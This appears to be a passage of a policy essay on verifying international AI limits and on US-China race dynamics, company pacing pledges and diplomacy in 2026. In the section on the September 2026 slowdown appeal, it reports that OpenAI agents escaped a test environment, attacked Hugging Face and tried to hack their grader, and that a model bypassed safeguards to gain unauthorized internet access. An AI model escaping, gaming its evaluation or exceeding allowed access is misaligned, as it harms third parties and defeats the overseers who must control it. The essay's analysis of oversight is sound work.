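*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a much less demanding agreement, in which an agency resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, would set safety standards and share the benefits of AI. Its inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. They might check a few randomly chosen racks for tampering with the remote monitoring, and would see as little as possible of a company's secrets. Companies could keep training larger models as long as they met the standards, so the agreement would slow progress far less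 than the MIRI draft, but it would be much easier to verify.

### Finding the data centers and counting the chips

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared data centers do only what their owners report, and that nobody is running an undeclared one.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A cluster of that size fits in a 2,000-square-meter building, and few ordinary buildings that small need a row of cooling towers. A cluster a tenth as large is harder to identify because it can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. In one test, software analyzing satellite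 images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

Electricity records can reveal smaller clusters. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. The cluster draws this power day and night, whereas most businesses use far less when closed. Utilities already look for loads like this. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites of roughly this size. BC Hydro compared the electricity on its lines with its customers' meter readings and cut the theft by more than 80%.

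But BC Hydro could trust its own meters, whereas American inspectors would need Chinese data, which a government with a secret project could falsify. Parshall also leaves aside clusters with their own power supply.

Counting chips would give inspectors a separate check. So few companies make AI processors and their memory that inspectors could record each new chip at a handful of sites, though they would also need access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei. Chips already sold would be harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they think more work could reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. Nvidia has had trouble saying where Megaspeed's chips went, which suggests that a complete register would take a lot of work.

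### Checking what the chips do

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). In ordinary training, thousands of chips process a batch of data, exchange their results and start the next batch together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect this kind of training, and that hiding it is expensive. An earlier experiment they cite measured the current in the cables of individual chips and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, though some ways of disguising training still worked.

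A power meter can't show which model a company is training or whether it uses forbidden methods. To check that, inspectors could rerun part of the work:

1. The company declares what its chips did and keeps the code and data.
2. A device on the network cables, called a tap, records fingerprints of the data that passed between the chips.
3. Inspectors pick some of the declared work at random and repeat it on a small computer that both governments trust.
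4. They compare the results with the recorded fingerprints.
5. They add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done, given the power they used.

If a data center ran at full power for a month but its declared work accounted for only 70% of that use, the company would have to explain the rest. The trusted computer could report only whether the numbers match, so the foreign inspectors would never see the model.

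Verification tools work only in small trials so far. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the attacks that succeed. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the U.S. government in July 2026 to support such tools.

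Eventually chips could do some of the checking, by keeping a secure log of their work or running only with a license. This could be the most precise method, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and off-chip devices until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues think good on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. Governments would then have to replace existing chips or spend another year or two retrofitting them.

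Until then, people would have to do much of the verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. An inspector who can't tell what a cluster is computing can still confirm that it is switched off. Governments can also interview researchers, spy on each other and reward whistleblowers. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak.

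*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, also finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

| Method | What it can check | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Data centers above about 10 megawatts | In use |
| Electricity records | Smaller clusters on the grid | In use against power theft; needs honest data |
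| Chip register | Where new chips go | Feasible, but no international register exists |
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared sites, including whether chips are off | Routine in nuclear plants |
| Power meters in data centers | Whether chips are training a model | Shown in research |
| Network taps and rerun work | Which model, code and data a company used | Pilots on single racks |
| On-chip mechanisms | The same, in more detail and from a distance | Two to five years of development |
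| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Anything that people know about | Available, with uncertain results |

### A hidden cluster

Suppose a government declares most of its chips but hides 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit in a day and a half. In a year they could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 12 times what GPT-4 took. That could be enough to win a race in which everyone else had stopped, though not today's race. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger sites would be hard to conceal.

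Nuclear inspections show how states can hide violations and how inspectors can find them. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research center and found nothing wrong, but they were allowed to check only what Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment program, partly in other buildings at the same center. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that accept it.

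The inspectors did better in North Korea, where in 1992 they analyzed samples from its plutonium plant and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Nuclear material leaves traces that are hard to remove, but a chip keeps no record of a training run it did last year. The closest equivalent is to count the chips. If factory records show 50,000 chips delivered and inspectors find 40,000, the government has to explain the difference. A chip register is therefore much more useful if governments start it before anyone has a reason to hide chips.

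Whistleblowers might also expose a hidden cluster, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on them. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, which took effect in 1975 without inspections. At about the same time, the Soviets began expanding their weapons program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

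The Soviet Union, a closed state, kept most of a very large bioweapons program secret for about 15 years, even after a fatal accident. Hiding an AI project would be somewhat difficult because it needs a lot of electricity and chips from a few known factories. But 10,000 H100 chips use only about 10 megawatts and need far fewer staff than the Soviet program's Biopreparat agency had.

A private company without a government's protection would find it harder to hide a training run. Parshall considers a company that splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among about 130 clusters of 16 H100s, each inside a building that uses at least five times as much electricity as the cluster. The United States has about 235,000 such buildings. Inspectors would need to visit fewer than 3,000 of them a year, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. For comparison, the U.S. workplace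 safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

Far more visits would be needed near the MIRI limit. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what the draft allows, would need only three such clusters, so the same calculation gives about 74,000 visits a year. Random inspection is therefore a good way to enforce a high cap but not a low one. A violation that small matters little today but would matter more as algorithms improve.

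Training across many sites may also become easier. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that such training could already exceed the proposed caps without monitored hardware, but that combining chip registers with whistleblowers, challenge inspections and intelligence would restore oversight. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

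### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall at the same rate to keep forbidding equally capable models. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft's current threshold for monitoring. The size limit for unmonitored clusters would also have to fall threefold each year, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years.

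A fixed limit on training compute would still let capability grow as algorithms improve. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft allows. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run within the limit would match it by early 2027. The highest proposed cap is a thousand times the lowest, but progress at that rate would cover the difference in only about six years. A single discovery can also bring much of that progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have saved as much compute as about two years of algorithmic progress.

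The drafters would ban research because of these problems. The compute cap alone would slow research somewhat, since laboratories need large experiments to learn which methods work at scale. Parshall reports that Rahman assumes efficiency would grow by 50% a year under a treaty like MIRI's, instead of threefold. At that rate, the limit for unmonitored clusters would take nearly seven years to fall to one H100. That would give governments much more time, but not the decades the drafters think might be necessary.

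A research ban would also be harder to verify than a cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people and track where they work, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might still pursue a new approach unnoticed. In this respect the ban resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than nuclear safeguards, because a small team leaves little for inspectors to count.

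A company could also obey the training cap while thousands of copies of an existing model looked for better algorithms. The drafters concentrated on training because, they wrote in 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. But Anthropic's models already lead a substantial share of its research. Inspectors would have to monitor what the models are working on, which is more intrusive than checking whether the chips are training. Scher and colleagues expected this to get harder the longer governments waited.

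### A country that leaves

The MIRI draft lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, compared with three months in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over its large AI clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may attack its data centers.

It is hard to imagine the United States or China complying with a requirement to give up its chips before leaving the agreement. A government that leaves in order to race has no reason to do so, and it may not give notice at all. It would still have the data centers on its own territory, so it could send the inspectors home and resume large training runs within days. North Korea did something similar with nuclear technology when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. United Nations sanctions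 have not made it give up its weapons.

Inspections at least kept other governments informed of what North Korea was doing, and they would do the same under an AI treaty. If a country expelled the inspectors, its rival would know that day and could restart its own program with the chips it had kept. The country that left first might gain a few weeks, much less than it could gain by cheating in secret for a year. Good verification therefore makes open withdrawal less attractive, even if no government is willing to bomb a data center.

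Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or both could move important clusters to a third country. New chips could also need regular permission from several governments to keep running. These measures would make a country take longer to restart, which matters more than the notice period. But they would also let a rival shut down much of a country's economy once businesses depend on AI, and hackers would target the switches.

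The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that a more ordinary agreement can work without complete trust. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and allowed each other 13 years of inspections, with permanent monitors outside certain factories. The treaty had lasted more than 30 years when the United States left in 2019, saying that Russia was cheating. A similar agreement on AI would be harder because AI systems are harder to count than missiles and become three times easier to build every year.

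## Does competition with China rule out a slowdown?

The risk that China takes the lead is a good argument against a long halt by the United States alone. It is a much weaker argument against a slowdown of a few months, and it doesn't apply to a slowdown that China joins. This risk leads many Americans who worry about AI to oppose slowing it down. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies asked to go slower despite this risk. President Trump rejected the idea, and the companies have since imposed only short delays on themselves.

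The argument needs four premises:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. China is close enough to overtake.
3. China overtaking would be worse than the risks of going fast.
4. No enforceable agreement could get both countries to slow down.

The first premise isn't enough by itself, because a rival that keeps going but stays ten years behind is no reason to hurry.

### Would China keep going?

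Dario Amodei himself defended this premise in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is so valuable and nobody could make them stop. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Martin describes a broader fatalism in the industry, the belief that if people can invent a technology, someone eventually will.

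Chinese companies' behavior so far fits the premise. They have distilled American models, and buyers in China pay a premium for smuggled chips. They would be unlikely to do either if they were content to go slowly. But they have done this while American companies were racing. Nobody knows how they would respond to an American slowdown, because there hasn't been a long one.

China might also slow down without meaning to, since its companies would have fewer new American models to distill. They would still have their own research and whatever they could steal, so they would probably lose some speed but not stop.

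### Could China overtake?

Chinese public models were four to eight months behind American ones up to mid-2026. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the United States stopped AI development completely, a lead that short could disappear within a year.

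A partial slowdown uses up the lead more gradually. If the leader is six months ahead and works at half its normal pace, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the follower catches up after a year. At 90% of its normal pace, the leader would stay ahead for five years.

Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead, especially for companies short of chips. Justin Lin, then at Alibaba, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking American ones within three to five years, but he presumably assumed that the American companies would not slow down. His estimate is therefore some reassurance about a slowdown of a few months, but very little about a halt of several years.

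The United States can also slow China down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that this is part of Amodei's answer to the China objection. Amodei supports the three export control bills now before Congress and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the lead is nine months and tighter controls cut China's pace by a quarter, China would lose six months over two years. American companies could then fall 15 months behind their own schedule before China caught up.

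### Would losing be worse than hurrying?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that had superintelligence to itself might be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and China's government doesn't answer to voters. Someone who thinks AI is fairly easy to control has good reason to accept the third premise.

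The case for a slowdown became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a hacking test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group and that the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

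If nobody can control the AI, it matters much less which country built it. Suppose slowing down cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance that China gets ahead from 10% to 40%. Slowing down is then the better choice only if China getting ahead is less than a third as bad as losing control. These probabilities are invented, and slowing down would reduce the danger by less than this if a Chinese company in the lead were more reckless than an American one.

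### Is a deal out of reach?

Inspectors could check declared data centers fairly well but would struggle to find hidden clusters or forbidden research. So a strict, fully enforceable deal is not possible today, though a more modest one might be. The U.S. and Chinese governments have agreed on very little so far, but Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

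This premise is difficult to judge because nobody has tried very hard to get a deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

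Pausing for talks would use up the American lead. If American companies were six months ahead and paused for nine months of negotiations, they could be behind by the time the talks failed. A fixed end date for the pause would limit that risk, but China would then know how long it had to wait.

The argument doesn't collapse completely if one of its premises is false. The table shows what the other three would still support.

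| False premise | What the United States could do | What would still be risky |
|---|---|---|
| China would keep going | Slow down alone while China also holds back | Promising to slow down whatever China does |
| China is close enough to overtake | Slow down alone by less than its lead | Stopping for years |
| Overtaking would be worse than haste | Slow down alone for as long as safety work takes | Expecting to stay ahead |
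| No deal is available | Slow down together with China | Slowing down alone for long |

### When racing is the best reply

Suppose the U.S. and Chinese governments must each choose between slowing down and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first. In the middle column, both governments mainly want to win, and in the last column, both mainly fear losing control of AI.

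| Outcome | Both want to win | Both fear losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the United States slows down | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Only China slows down | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Governments that mainly want to win face a prisoner's dilemma, so they will race. If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 by slowing down together.

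Governments that fear losing control do best by matching each other's choice. If the United States thinks China will slow down with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) for slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for racing. Slowing down is better once *p* exceeds one half. Inspections or visible first steps could raise *p* enough to change the decision without changing what either government wants.

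The assurance a government needs depends on how much it would lose by slowing down alone. If that outcome scored −2 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed 80%. A country with a short lead therefore needs better evidence of its rival's intentions than one with a long lead.

Fast detection helps two governments slow down together even if both mainly want to win. If each side would notice within a few weeks that the other was racing, and then race too, cheating would gain very little. Both governments would in effect be choosing between slowing down together, worth 3, and racing together, worth 2. Assurance that the rival will slow down doesn't help, because it would make such a government even more eager to race.

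If a government rejects the third premise and expects a race to end in disaster, both countries racing is its worst outcome. It should therefore slow down even if its rival doesn't.

### The appeal of September 2026

American AI companies face the same dilemma with one another, as both Axios and Martin point out. Over the summer, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). By 11 September, Sam Altman had raised the idea at an OpenAI staff meeting of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue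 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

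1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, about the same access as its employees. The evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
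3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In Part 2, Amodei adds that the United States should keep its export controls on China in the meantime.

He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. Current models are strong enough for this, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

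Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, all within 24 hours according to Martin. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman called the embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised to do the same. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he also admitted putting safety first would involve a trade-off, but thought it was worth making to maintain confidence in American companies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

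Reporters asked Trump about the appeal on 13 September. According to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed Down* (Hopkins, 2026), he blamed "very negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said whoever wins with AI wins. He reportedly announced an "AI Force" as well.

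Trump's answer fits the middle column of the payoff table, where winning matters most. Amodei's position is closer to the last column, because he would slow down if others did but won't let an authoritarian state win the race.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump hosted executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord includes independent audits and protections against AI accessing systems without permission, and that Trump plans a ten-person oversight board. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding.

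The accord recommends steps like the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, but it doesn't include a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Some critics had already objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. A shared limit on the pace of AI development could benefit the leading company, since its rivals would have less chance to catch up. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to make the decision, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be wrong.

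### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety work. It might move researchers and chips from improving models to studying how they behave, or delay training the next model until its security is better. It might also stop using its newest model for research until testers have examined it. Each of these lets competitors catch up a little, and the company can continue only while it is still ahead.

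An American company's lead over its domestic rivals is usually shorter than its lead over Chinese companies. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI catches up after two months of delay. If all the American companies slow down together, the Chinese company catches up after eight months of delay. Rivalry between American companies could therefore prevent them from using most of their lead over China to slow down.

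Slowing down together requires trust, and these companies have little. Each can see what the others release but not what they train or use in-house. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises, as bank supervisors do for a government. Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, even for safety reasons.

Investors also punish restraint. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September appeal and that AI investment could make up as much as 2.5% of American economic output in 2027. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with its own on 19 November and raised $81 billion, a record for such a sale, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic now has public shareholders who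 could lose money if it slows down and its rivals don't.

Even eight months would fall short of the year or two Amodei hopes for, unless export controls slowed China too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he considers a deal with China necessary.

### What the companies have done since

OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack. In September it delayed training its most powerful models again because a model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Later that month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,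 proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Anthropic announced two measures the same day. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

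Lifland has estimated how much these measures would delay two milestones. His figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty. For the waiting periods, he assumes that companies keep to them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
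| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He expects the six-week training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and the company can use what it learns when training starts.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the process that accelerates progress. If each new model speeds up work on the next, keeping a model out of research for two weeks delays every later model too. But these delays are still small compared with the American lead, so the fear that China will overtake the U.S. is a weak objection to them.

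### Can a government hold a model back?

Amodei wants Congress to give the government a defined legal process for blocking the training, internal use and release of dangerous models. Lifland agrees, but expects officials' decisions to be contested because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He prefers a limit on the compute that companies may use for AI research, which would slow them down without requiring proof that a particular model was dangerous.

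The U.S. government reportedly had Anthropic withdraw its strongest models for about twenty days in June 2026. If so, the government can already keep a finished model from customers for a few weeks. A withdrawal would also stop Chinese companies from distilling the model while it lasted. But it wouldn't necessarily slow development, because the company can still use the model in its own research and continue training the next one. To delay the next model, officials would have to control work inside the laboratory, and they have no such power over laboratories in China.

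## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had promised to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed that people should take part in major military decisions. None of these commitments is legally binding. American officials could influence how fast Chinese laboratories work only through an agreement, and the two governments have none that limits the pace of AI development in either country.

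### From Lima to Beijing

The clearest joint statement is still about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement in nearly the same words. It required little change from either government, since neither was known to be planning to leave that decision to a machine, and they offered no way to verify compliance.

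The wider talks on AI had already stalled by then. Fudan University traces them to a summit near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two sides then agreed to a second round. That round seems never to have happened. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) states that the May 2024 meeting was still the last official AI dialogue when Donald Trump visited Beijing two years later.

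During that visit, from 13 to 15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue began four months later.

### The September texts

The American companies appealed for a slowdown less than two weeks before the next summit, and neither government welcomed it. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Trump called the warnings about AI a conspiracy to give China the advantage, while Chinese officials and media saw them as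 a tactic to give the United States the advantage.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security.

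Xi came to the White House four days later. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). China had indeed rejected a slowdown, but The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards.

Each government then published its own text. ChinaTechNews quotes both.

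| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The texts differ only in their name for the technology and, slightly, in how they word the date of the next exchange. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The name doesn't matter much, but the difference is a reason to check other American claims about what China has accepted.

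The governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which saw no major breakthrough. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as writing that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### What is unknown about the incident channel

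An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese banks, Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack. American officials could quickly call them to explain what had happened and perhaps help them stop the agents.

The public texts don't explain how this would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also not publicly known whether the channel is working yet.

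The threshold matters. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer did little damage and hit a company based in the United States, so it might not have counted as a threat to national security. But researchers learned more from it about the danger of AI agents than they would have from many accidents that did more harm. A threshold low enough to include such cases would also require companies to report them to their own governments, and governments to reveal what their best models can do. Officials would be tempted to keep quiet, as Soviet officials did about the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

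A hotline is also useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the U.S. defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call even though the two countries had a military hotline. An AI channel may work better if it connects technical staff who talk every week and can answer without a minister's permission.

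Another weakness is that the dialogue is part of the trade talks. This has helped so far because Bessent and He meet often. But China suspended military and climate talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the U.S. House visited Taiwan, and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also stop the AI talks.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described his hopes for the November round in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

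Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology.

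Bessent described a more specific agreement on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the one interview:

- Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

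*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The broadest version would require a person to take part whenever software chose a target for a single drone, while the narrowest would let a general approve an offensive and leave the rest to machines.

Even the broadest version might change little. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it later defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. That version would also be very hard to verify, because outsiders can't see whether a person approved a strike or how long that person had to consider it.

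Beijing's account differs from Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua doesn't mention military decisions. It also attributes the AI remarks only to Xi, but reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up a plan for stable relations in general.

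This doesn't contradict Bessent, since AI under human control would presumably include military AI, and governments often leave things out of their summaries. But Trump and Xi had an obvious opportunity to put the agreement in writing when they signed a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin the same day. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI or repeat the sentence from Lima.

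It isn't clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's summary nor AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions a separate session. Officials may have treated the summit as the next exchange.

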